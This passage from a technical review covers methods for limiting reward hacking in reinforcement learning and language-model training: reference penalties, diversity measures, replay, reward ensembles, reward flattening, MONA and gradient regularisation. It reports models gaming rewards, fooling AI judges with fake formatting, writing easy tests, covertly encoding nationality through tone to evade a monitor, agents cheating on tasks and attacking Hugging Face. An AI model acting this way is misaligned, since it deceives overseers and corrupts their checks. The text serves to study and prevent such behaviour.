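1. The agent first learns to predict rewards and long-run values from experiences that contain no hacks.
2. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it.
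3. It scores both copies using the reward and value predictions that the agent had before the new experience.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

In the box-moving task, a copy of the agent that learns about the false bonus spends its time pressing the tile and stops moving the box up. The agent's existing predictions give that behaviour a low score, so the agent never learns from the bonus. Harmless discoveries, such as a shorter route, raise the score, so the agent does learn from them.

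Across the four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary training hacked the proxy. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the method. The method also shifts much of the difficulty to getting suitable initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward predictions learned from hack-free experience, training still matched the true-reward policy in five of the seven tasks, but the hacking returned in the supervisor task. The method also can't reject a hack to which the initial predictions already assign high reward, such as collecting boosts in a boat race instead of finishing it. For the tomato task, it needed a world model whose predictions the bucket doesn't distort.

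### What the penalty does for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the kind of experiment that Laidlaw and colleagues ran on their language model. A large reward model stands in for human judgement and supplies the "gold" reward. Smaller reward models, trained on its judgements, serve as proxies. As training on a proxy continues, the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score peaks and then falls.

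Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting model. Penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as runs without a penalty, but settled earlier on it, so the penalty worked much like stopping the run early. Gao et al. cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues' results confirm that long training without a penalty can ruin a language model, but they don't show whether a penalty is better than stopping early. Their unpenalised runs continued to the end, and a copy saved partway through might have beaten the reference model. The chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, which is weak evidence that the form of the penalty matters as well as the stopping point.

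The two penalties differed most clearly in reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. With the chi-squared penalty, the median run won 52.8% of comparisons, and all five runs won between 52% and 54%. With the KL penalty at its best strength, the median was 51.5%, but one of the five runs hacked the proxy and won only 11.9%.

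The 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores seem not to reflect most of that failure. The scores for the five KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so no run's score can have been far from the others, whereas training without a penalty lowered the score by about 7. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a model directly on this reward because they found it could be hacked too. The language-model row is therefore less trustworthy than the others, and nobody knows how much improvement the penalties prevented there. The improvement they allowed was small, since a model no better than the reference would win 50% of comparisons.

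### Why some developers have dropped the penalty

Some developers now train without a reference penalty in RLVR, where an automatic check supplies the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give GLM-4.5, from Z.ai, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as examples. They say developers drop the penalty because it slows training and may not improve performance, and they cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton for this.

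The case for a penalty is also weaker when the reward is a fixed rule, such as a program that compares a final answer with the correct one. Unlike a learned reward model, such a program doesn't become less accurate as the trained model's writing changes.

A KL penalty lowers performance most on very hard problems, where developers have most to gain from further training. This follows from the formula for the best policy under the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1. The best policy's odds of a correct answer are then the starting model's odds multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy solves it 96% of the time, so the penalty lowers performance only slightly. If the starting model solves it once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only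 2% of the time. At β = 0.2, the best policy solves even the one-in-1,000 problem only 13% of the time.

Suppose the starting model reaches the right answer honestly 10% of the time and passes the check by a trick 0.1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so by the same formula the penalty keeps their odds at 100 to 1, and at any β above zero the best policy uses the trick in about 1% of its passing answers. Without a penalty, a policy that always passes by the trick scores as high as one that always passes honestly. The trained model may still mostly answer honestly, as the starting model did, but only because training hasn't gone far enough to change that.

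The penalty's poor reputation may come partly from the faulty implementation that Shah and colleagues tested, which puts the log-ratio in the loss. A developer who compared that version with no penalty could easily conclude that penalties are useless.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving out the penalty risks hacking when the reward comes from a learned reward model or an AI judge. In one of their runs, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters scored the answers of a half-billion-parameter model training on school maths problems. The judge had the correct answers, but the model still learned to fool it, and the model's true reward collapsed. Rule-based rewards aren't entirely safe either, because they often include points for putting the answer in the required format, and Ackermann and colleagues found that training can focus too much on those points.

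It is less clear how much hacking the large developers have caused by dropping the penalty. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks, but it compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their penalties. A direct test would train the same model with and without a penalty, then compare how often each version passes by cheating. The check used in training can't measure this, because it gives honest and dishonest passes the same score.

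## Does a reference penalty preserve or reduce diversity?

Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues included the reference penalty partly to prevent mode collapse, in which a language model settles on one kind of output. But models trained with a penalty can lose variety too. RLHF normally includes one, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) as early evidence that reinforcement learning improves a language model's quality but reduces its diversity.

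### What counts as variety

Researchers measure diversity in several ways, and one measure can rise while another falls. Entropy, −Σ π(y)·ln π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over responses, including wrong answers and trivial rewordings. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, and distinct@k is the average number of different correct solutions among k attempts.

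d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that pass@k and distinct@k can both rise simply because a model is right more often. They therefore propose measuring the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. This solution diversity is 0 if the model always finds the same solution and ½ if it splits its correct answers evenly between two. The number 1/(1 − D) gives the effective number of solutions.

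A model can be highly accurate and still produce very few different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 problems that ask for a valid colouring of a graph, with eight attempts at each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

These measures all concern a single prompt. A model can also lose variety across prompts, for example by answering every question with a bulleted list. Suppose the reference uses lists in half its answers and a reward model gives lists 0.2 extra points. At β = 0.1, the best penalised policy uses lists in 88% of its answers, whatever the question.

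### Why equally good answers keep their odds

The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference odds between any two responses by exp(reward difference/β), so two responses with equal reward keep their reference odds.

Suppose the reference policy answers a question wrongly 90% of the time, gives one correct answer 9% of the time and a different correct answer 1% of the time. Correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones receive 0. At β = 0.1, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of each correct answer against a wrong one by about 22,000. The odds between the two correct answers stay at 9 to 1 for every β above zero. The table compares this optimum with the reference and with a policy that always gives the more common correct answer.

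| Measure | Reference | Best penalised policy, β = 0.1 | One correct answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Entropy | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distinct@8 | 0.61 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Solution diversity | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Distinct@8 rises from 0.61 to 1.00 even when the policy collapses completely, because the reference so often finds no correct answer. Solution diversity reveals the collapse and shows that the penalised policy avoided it.

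Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that, without the penalty, the objective doesn't favor variety, because every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, even one that always repeats a single answer. With a very weak penalty, the best policy is almost exactly the reference with its wrong answers removed. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct.

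The same rule prevents the penalty from creating variety. The rarer answer starts with a tenth of the correct probability and can never get more. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the penalty in a way that shows why:

−KL(π‖ρ) = entropy of π + Σ π(y)·ln ρ(y).

The entropy term favours spreading probability evenly, while the other term favours responses that are common in the reference. The two terms balance when equally rewarded responses have the same relative probabilities as in the reference.

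*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the best penalised policy gives every option some probability if the reference does, and concludes that mode collapse can't happen. This is a weak guarantee, because the probability can be negligible. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference but differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they call a commonly used value, the better response becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

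### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the best policy under the usual objective often lacks diversity, so the problem would remain even with perfect training. One common cause they identify is a weak penalty, which turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. The other is that when answers earn equal rewards, a correct answer that the reference rarely gives stays rare at any penalty strength.

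If a rarer answer also has a higher reward, β determines which answer wins. Setting the odds in the rule to 1 gives the value at which the two are equally likely:

β = (r(a) − r(b)) / (ln ρ(b) − ln ρ(a)).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy did switch from the common answer to the rarer one when they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

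Swapping the two policies in the KL divergence does not avoid this, even though KL(ρ‖π) penalises a model for abandoning what the reference does. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy becomes π(y) = β·ρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so equally rewarded answers still keep their reference odds. The swapped penalty also leaves much more probability on wrong answers. In the example above, at β = 0.1, they have a probability of 8.9%, compared with 0.04% under the usual penalty. This may be why *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found that the usual direction worked better when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths. The paper suggests that the swapped version kept entropy higher than was useful.

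GX-Chen and colleagues' conclusion depends on a demanding standard of diversity, which requires all high-reward answers to have a high probability. A policy that keeps the probabilities of two correct answers at 9 to 1 fails this standard, but its solution diversity is no lower than the reference's. That policy hasn't collapsed by d'Aliberti and colleagues' definition, which requires solution diversity to fall during training.

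Their main language-model experiment shows a more severe loss of diversity. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2 in a required format, with a reward of 1 for either number. At every penalty strength they plotted, from 0.001 to 0.03, nearly every run ended up producing only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, but a few settled on 2. The ratio rule can't explain those few, because the best penalised policy would still have favoured 1. Something about the path of training must have caused the collapse.

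### How training can collapse before it reaches the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one such cause. They consider a policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible outcome, trained by small steps in the direction that most increases average reward. If p is an outcome's probability and A is its reward minus the current average reward, the log-odds of outcomes i and j change at the rate

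p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j.

Two correct answers have the same A, so the more common one gains probability faster. The model then produces it more often, which widens the gap further.

In the example with two correct answers, this equation implies that the more common answer goes from 9 times as likely as the other to about 240 times as likely by the time the model is 99% accurate. Solution diversity falls from 0.18 to 0.008. This change slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because A approaches zero, so diversity collapses more slowly than Sinha and colleagues' description of exponential growth suggests. If both answers start out equally common, they stay that way in theory, but chance differences in sampling soon make one more common than the other.

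Sinha and colleagues argue that a reference penalty opposes this feedback but stops it only if carefully tuned. In the example, the best policy under the penalty still has odds of 9 to 1, but once the model has nearly stopped giving the rare answer, training has to bring it back to reach those odds. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that as a solution becomes rarer, its chance of appearing in training and its expected influence on the next update both approach zero. A weak penalty may therefore do little in a run of realistic length.

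In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but reduced accuracy. They trained a small, one-layer language model to find paths between points in a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually produced only one path for each, and it got worse at new problems as its variety disappeared. With a penalty, it kept finding many different paths but was less accurate on the training problems.

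Their theory explains the trade-off. At any policy where training settles, the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(chance that the step leads to a valid path / penalty strength).

Valid steps that the starting model often takes therefore tend to remain common, and those it hardly ever takes don't easily become common. Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps if the starting model is reasonably capable and hurts if it is weak. The formula also allows a valid step to have zero probability, so the penalty isn't guaranteed to bring back a step the model has stopped taking.

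This seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, but they compare the penalised policy with one that gives every good answer often, whereas Wang, Shen and colleagues compare it with an unpenalised policy, which collapses.

Dymetman argues that collapse can also occur because a neural network may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly. Training must then settle for an imperfect policy, and a weak penalty makes accuracy count for much more than variety. In one of his examples, three of five possible outputs are valid. One policy is valid 93% of the time and divides its valid answers in the same proportions as the reference, for a solution diversity of 0.64. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives the same output 88% of the time, for a diversity of 0.19. By his formula, the second policy scores better on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Lowering β to improve accuracy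 can therefore cause the collapse the penalty was meant to prevent.

### Comparing the penalty with replay

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the penalty against a method that remembers solutions. Whenever the model finds a new correct solution to a training problem, their program stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem. During later training, it regularly makes the model practise the stored solutions, giving each the same weight however often the model found it. They call this mode replay.

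One study trained a model with half a billion parameters on five kinds of problem, using penalty strengths between 0.001 and 0.3. The strongest penalty had very different results on two of them.

| Task | Penalty (β = 0.3), solution diversity | Penalty, pass@8 | Replay, solution diversity | Replay, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

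In PantryPlan, the model chooses a set of ingredients for a snack that must meet nutritional limits. In MathIR, it solves an equation by picking a sequence of operations from a menu. On PantryPlan, the penalty did slightly better than replay at finding a correct answer and much better on diversity. On MathIR, the penalty kept a little more diversity, but the model failed most of the problems.

The ratio rule helps explain this. At β = 0.3, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' example, six ingredients give 64 possible sets, of which about 18 are valid on average. A random guess is therefore right about 28% of the time, and multiplying those odds by 28 raises accuracy to 92%. In MathIR, six operations and a limit of four steps allow 1,554 sequences, of which only about five are known to be correct. A random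 guess is right 0.3% of the time, and the same multiplication raises accuracy to only 8%. The actual model doesn't guess uniformly, but a penalty this strong leaves much less room for improvement on MathIR than in the ingredient example.

The PantryPlan result is also less impressive than it looks. The starting model already had a solution diversity of 0.91, and random guessing would score about 0.94. Random guessing would also find a correct answer within eight attempts on between 77% and 93% of the problems, depending on how the number of valid sets varies between them. The penalty kept the model close to a starting point that was already varied, on a task where varied guesses often include a correct answer.

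Still, solution diversity was worse with neither method, falling to zero on both tasks. In the runs for which d'Aliberti and colleagues report pass@8, it was then about 0.53 on PantryPlan and 0.46 on MathIR. A collapsed model gains nothing from extra attempts because it repeats the same wrong answer. Diversity and pass@8 were therefore both higher on PantryPlan with the penalty than with neither method, but on MathIR the penalty more than halved pass@8 and increased diversity only slightly.

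Among the other tasks, replay beat every penalty strength on graph colouring, but the penalty did better on short Python programs. A penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity had a lower pass@8 than replay, averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting model's diversity.

### Keeping variety without copying the reference

Replay can make a solution common even if the starting model rarely found it, but it can only store solutions that the model finds at least once. It also takes extra computation and needs a program to check whether two correct answers are different solutions. Replaying solutions with equal weight, rather than in proportion to how often the model found each one, added about 0.32 different correct solutions per eight attempts, with no clear change in pass@8.

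Most maths benchmarks check only the final answer, so replay stores just one solution per problem. Replay can still help on these benchmarks. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, ordinary training lowered pass@32 from 0.875 to 0.767, while training with replay gave 0.850. But another training algorithm, which gives more weight to successes when they are rare, also reached 0.850 without replay.

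GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward. They choose a threshold for a good answer and find the good answer z that the reference gives most often. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β·ln(ρ(z)/ρ(y)).

The added term cancels the reference's bias toward common answers. In the earlier example, the rarer correct answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, and the best policy gives both correct answers equally often. Below the threshold, the ordinary reward and penalty still apply. With this change, many runs of the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 produced each number about equally often.

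Results on open-ended chat were mixed. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 4.0 for the starting model to 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, while GRPO left it about the same. But a measure of diversity based on the answers' meaning fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193, about as much as under GRPO. The method also gives an excellent answer no advantage over one that barely meets the quality threshold.

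Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of being common. Training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In a simulated grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while this method found all four. However, mediocre outcomes also keep some probability. If one outcome has a reward of 2 and a hundred others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best outcome gets only 17% of the probability. This problem does not arise when every wrong answer gets zero reward.

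Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each possible step, also preserved variety in Wang, Shen and colleagues' path-finding task. All valid next steps ended up with the same value, so the learned values did not favour any one of them. But Q-learning needed a reward that checked every step. When the reward depended only on the finished path, accuracy fell to almost zero.

If the check can be fooled, replay and the two changes to the reward also make rare hacks more common. If the starting model passes a test by a trick once for every 100 honest passes, a reference penalty keeps the trick that rare, while a method that gives the trick and the honest solution equal probability raises the trick's share to 50%. d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a different solution may pass the check but be dangerous or costly.

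## Which other changes to the reward limit hacking?

A reference penalty discourages behaviour that the reference rarely shows, which includes good behaviour as well as hacks. Designers have tried other warning signs, lowering the reward when several reward models disagree about an answer, when a score is far above the normal range, when the reward depends on a chain of earlier steps, or when a small adjustment to the policy would sharply change its score.

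### Discounting doubtful reward

Suppose a designer trains three reward models on the same human comparisons, each from a different random starting point. They should agree about ordinary answers, which the comparisons cover well, but they may disagree about strange ones. Her best estimate of an answer's reward is then the average of the three scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes two more cautious estimates to train on. One is the lowest score that any of the reward models gives, and the other is

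average score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets how much disagreement counts. The table applies both to some invented scores, with λ = 0.1.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Hack that fools two reward models | 10, 9, −4 | 5.0 | −4 | 0.9 |
| Hack that fools all three | 10, 9, 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 |

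Training on the average score would still favour the first hack, but both cautious estimates rank it below the better answer. Using the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the hack. Neither estimate helps with the second hack.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that training a language model on one reward model did not improve its score from another reward model trained on the same data, so much of the apparent gain came from the first reward model's own quirks. Using a group of reward models reduced this problem, and it worked better when the models had differed since pretraining, the long first phase of learning from general text, than when they differed only in the final fine-tuning. But some hacks survived because all the reward models made similar errors. A bias in the human comparisons, such as a liking for long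 answers, would reach every reward model that learns from them.

Using several reward models also takes more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less of both, in which the reward models share one network and differ only in a final layer. Sharing a network may weaken the protection, since reward models with more in common are likely to share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which reward models that differed only in a final layer resisted hacking less well than ones with small adjustments throughout the network.

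Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, also counts disagreement between the people who supply the rewards. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

average value / (1 + λ·(½m + ½h)),

where m is the standard deviation of five learned estimates of the action's long-run value and h is the standard deviation of three annotators' rewards for it. If an action has an average value of 20, m = 1, h = 3 and λ = 1, its score is 20/3, or about 6.7. A reliable action worth 10 would beat it.

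Singha tested this in a small grid with a goal worth 10 points and a trap that adds 4 points to the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Method | Trap visits per episode | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 | 57.8 | −19.8 |
| Discounted by both kinds of disagreement | 0 | 9.1 | −4.0 |

An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount its scores still visited the trap 13.5 times. Discounting only for disagreement among the value estimates reduced this to 4 visits, and discounting only for disagreement among the annotators reduced it to 9.

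This is an easy test, because the annotators were three programs that Singha wrote to disagree about the trap. One scores it realistically, one scores it as mildly attractive and one scores it at random. A trap that all three misjudged in the same way would be much harder to detect. The agent's true return stayed below zero, so it avoided the trap without doing well at the task. The exact counts are uncertain, because Singha reports 141 trap visits for ordinary learning in one table and about 4,290 in another for the same 10-by-10 grid, although the discount removes about 93% of visits in both.

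Another weakness is that the formula raises the scores of uncertain actions when their values are negative, because dividing a negative number by more than 1 brings it closer to zero. With a denominator of 3, an uncertain action worth −6 scores −2 and beats a reliable one worth −3. Singha's proofs that the formula penalises uncertainty assume positive values. Subtracting a multiple of the disagreement, as in the earlier formula, avoids this problem.

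### Flattening high rewards

A designer with only one reward model can't measure disagreement, but she can distrust very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r for an answer with

1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of the reference policy's answer to the same prompt. This S-shaped function is called a sigmoid. An answer that scores the same as the reference answer earns 0.5. One that scores a point higher earns 0.73, one that scores five points higher earns 0.993, and nothing can earn more than 1.

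The first extra point therefore adds 0.23 to the reward, while all the points after the fifth add less than 0.01 combined. Once a model reliably beats the reference by five points, it gains almost nothing by finding a strange output that scores fifty. Under the usual model of human choice, the new reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference answer.

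Flattening the reward shrinks a hack's lead over other responses without changing its rank. In the earlier three-response example, the hack's proxy reward is 9 points above the ordinary answer's, and the better answer's is 1 point above. If flattening uses the ordinary answer as the comparison, these leads shrink to 0.50 and 0.23. With a KL penalty of strength 0.125, the best policy then gives the better answer 72% of the time and the hack 2%. Its expected true reward is 1.59, compared with about 1.31 for the best KL penalty on the original reward. Without any penalty, the best policy would still always hack, because the hack still has the highest proxy reward.

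Limiting the reward also helps with heavy tails. The policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart* earned a huge average proxy reward from outputs they almost never gave. If no output can earn more than 1, an output that a model gives once in 10,000 times adds at most 0.0001 to the average.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train a language model with 2 billion parameters on several versions of the reward. An AI judge then compared the model's answers from before and after training, with a correction for length. A model that hadn't changed would win 50% of the comparisons.

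| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0% |
| Score from a reward model made by averaging the parameters of five others | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits follow the running average, so the upper limit rises as hacking raises the scores. The rescaled reward did nearly as well as the sigmoid even though it doesn't flatten high scores, which suggests that most of the sigmoid's benefit comes from the limit itself.

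It is less clear how much flattening adds to a well-chosen reference penalty. The runs in the table used a KL penalty strength of only 0.005. In another test, Fu and colleagues also got a better win rate when they raised the strength from 0.01 to 0.1. Flattening or rescaling the reward makes the same penalty count for more, so part of the benefit may come from effectively strengthening the penalty.

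Fu and colleagues give a different explanation. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and they argue that very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which leads to overly large policy updates. Their other experiments support this. Flattening prevented a collapse in two larger models trained with PPO, but it had less effect with GRPO, which has no critic. Flattening made little difference to a fourth model, which never collapsed.

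Flattening also makes an excellent answer earn barely more than a good one when both score far above the reference. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main benefit was that the win rate stayed high for longer, so the designer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Rewarding each step on its own

An agent can also hack a reward by preparing the ground in one step and collecting in a later one, without an unusual score at either step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it because each action gets credit for every reward that follows:

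credit for an action = reward now + expected later rewards.

Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

credit for an action = reward now + approval.

The overseer bases her approval on how useful she expects the action to be, and she gives it without seeing the result. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to her.

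In one experiment with MONA, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. An AI judge scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the model's code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward for passing to the credit for writing the tests, which gives 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA leaves out the later reward, so the credit is 0.9 either way and easy tests bring no advantage.

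Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on this task with both methods, using identical rewards. Ordinary training produced easy tests and a higher measured reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced better code despite a lower measured reward. The set-up was somewhat artificial because they told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

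In the second test, a model reviews loan applications. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision always matches the applicant's nationality but matches the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model gets more reward if it covertly signals nationality in the rewritten version. With ordinary training, the model learned to do this through tone, describing the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion. The monitor did not detect the signal. Under MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information.

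The third test is a grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when a block goes in, but the agent can score twice by pushing a block in front of the camera. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many future steps the agent took into account. An agent that considered only the current step and received accurate approval did the task as intended, while one that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent had to look a few steps ahead to do the task at all, but some intermediate number of steps still gave good performance without the hack.

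The overseer must not base her approval on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used its result as the approval for the summary. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to the profitable decision. Asking better-informed forecasters to predict the reward carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why they predicted it.

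MONA also fails to teach good plans whose value nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA probably wouldn't have taught it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because winning is the true goal. But when the reward is unreliable, a surprising plan may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer often can't tell which.

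MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A model could also flatter the user if the overseer likes flattery. The designer can make each step short enough to evaluate properly, but shorter steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they assumed designers could still detect hacks and correct the reward before much harm occurred. The following year, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which casts some doubt on that assumption. But nobody has shown that MONA works on tasks as long as those such agents now perform.

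### Preferring flat regions of the reward

Ackermann and colleagues don't rely on an overseer or a second reward model. They train the policy to maximise

average proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient describes how quickly the average proxy reward changes as the network's parameters change, so the penalty is large where a small adjustment would change the reward a lot. They call this gradient regularisation.

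Their argument connects steepness with errors in three steps.

1. Penalising the gradient steers training towards broad, flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the proxy reward.
2. At such a maximum, similar responses usually get similar proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward also varies only gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their proxy rewards must be an error.

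Suppose the true rewards of two nearly identical answers differ by 0.1 and their proxy rewards by 3. The proxy implies that people would prefer the first answer 95% of the time, while the true rewards imply 52%. A policy at a sharp maximum produces many such pairs, so the proxy is inaccurate on its outputs.

The gradient penalty discourages training from climbing a steep slope toward a sharp maximum. It doesn't lower the score of a sharp maximum that training has already reached, because the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however narrow.

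Ackermann and colleagues compared this penalty with a KL penalty on three kinds of task. For RLHF, the table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed set of reference answers. The other two tasks used school maths problems, one with rewards from a rule that checks the answer and its format, the other with rewards from an AI judge. For these, the table shows the percentage of problems the models got right.

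| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| RLHF, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| RLHF, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths with a rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
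| Maths with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and the difference was largest with the AI judge. Models trained without the penalty fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient grew as this hack began, as the argument implies it should.

In the rule-based task, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, most clearly in the smaller model, which fits some developers' reasons for dropping it. The gradient penalty raised accuracy, but the models followed the required format slightly less well. On a harder set of maths problems, the accuracy of a model trained without a penalty rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the hardest categories, then fell to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose to 16.2% and stayed there.

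The gradient penalty adds little computation. To estimate its effect, the program shifts the parameters slightly and computes the gradient again on the same responses. In one set-up this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The designer also has to choose γ, much as she would choose β for a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty, so their comparison doesn't favour the gradient penalty by tuning it more carefully.

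The theory is less certain than these results. It assumes that actions vary continuously, whereas a language model picks from a fixed list of tokens. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, which is doubtful in maths, where one wrong digit makes an answer worthless. The experiments used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and nobody has reported whether the advantage holds for models as large as current commercial ones.

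Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the proxy can be wrong even where it is flat. The gradient penalty could then encourage hacking, and a small gradient would falsely reassure the designer. They didn't see this in their experiments, but it could plausibly happen if a reward model slightly overrated each additional sentence. The reward would have no sharp peak to avoid, but a model trained on it could learn to write ever longer answers.

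### Where each change expects the proxy to fail

Each of these four changes depends on a different guess about where the proxy's errors are. A KL penalty, for example, works best if they lie far from the reference policy's behaviour.

| Change | Where it expects errors | A hack it would miss |
|---|---|---|
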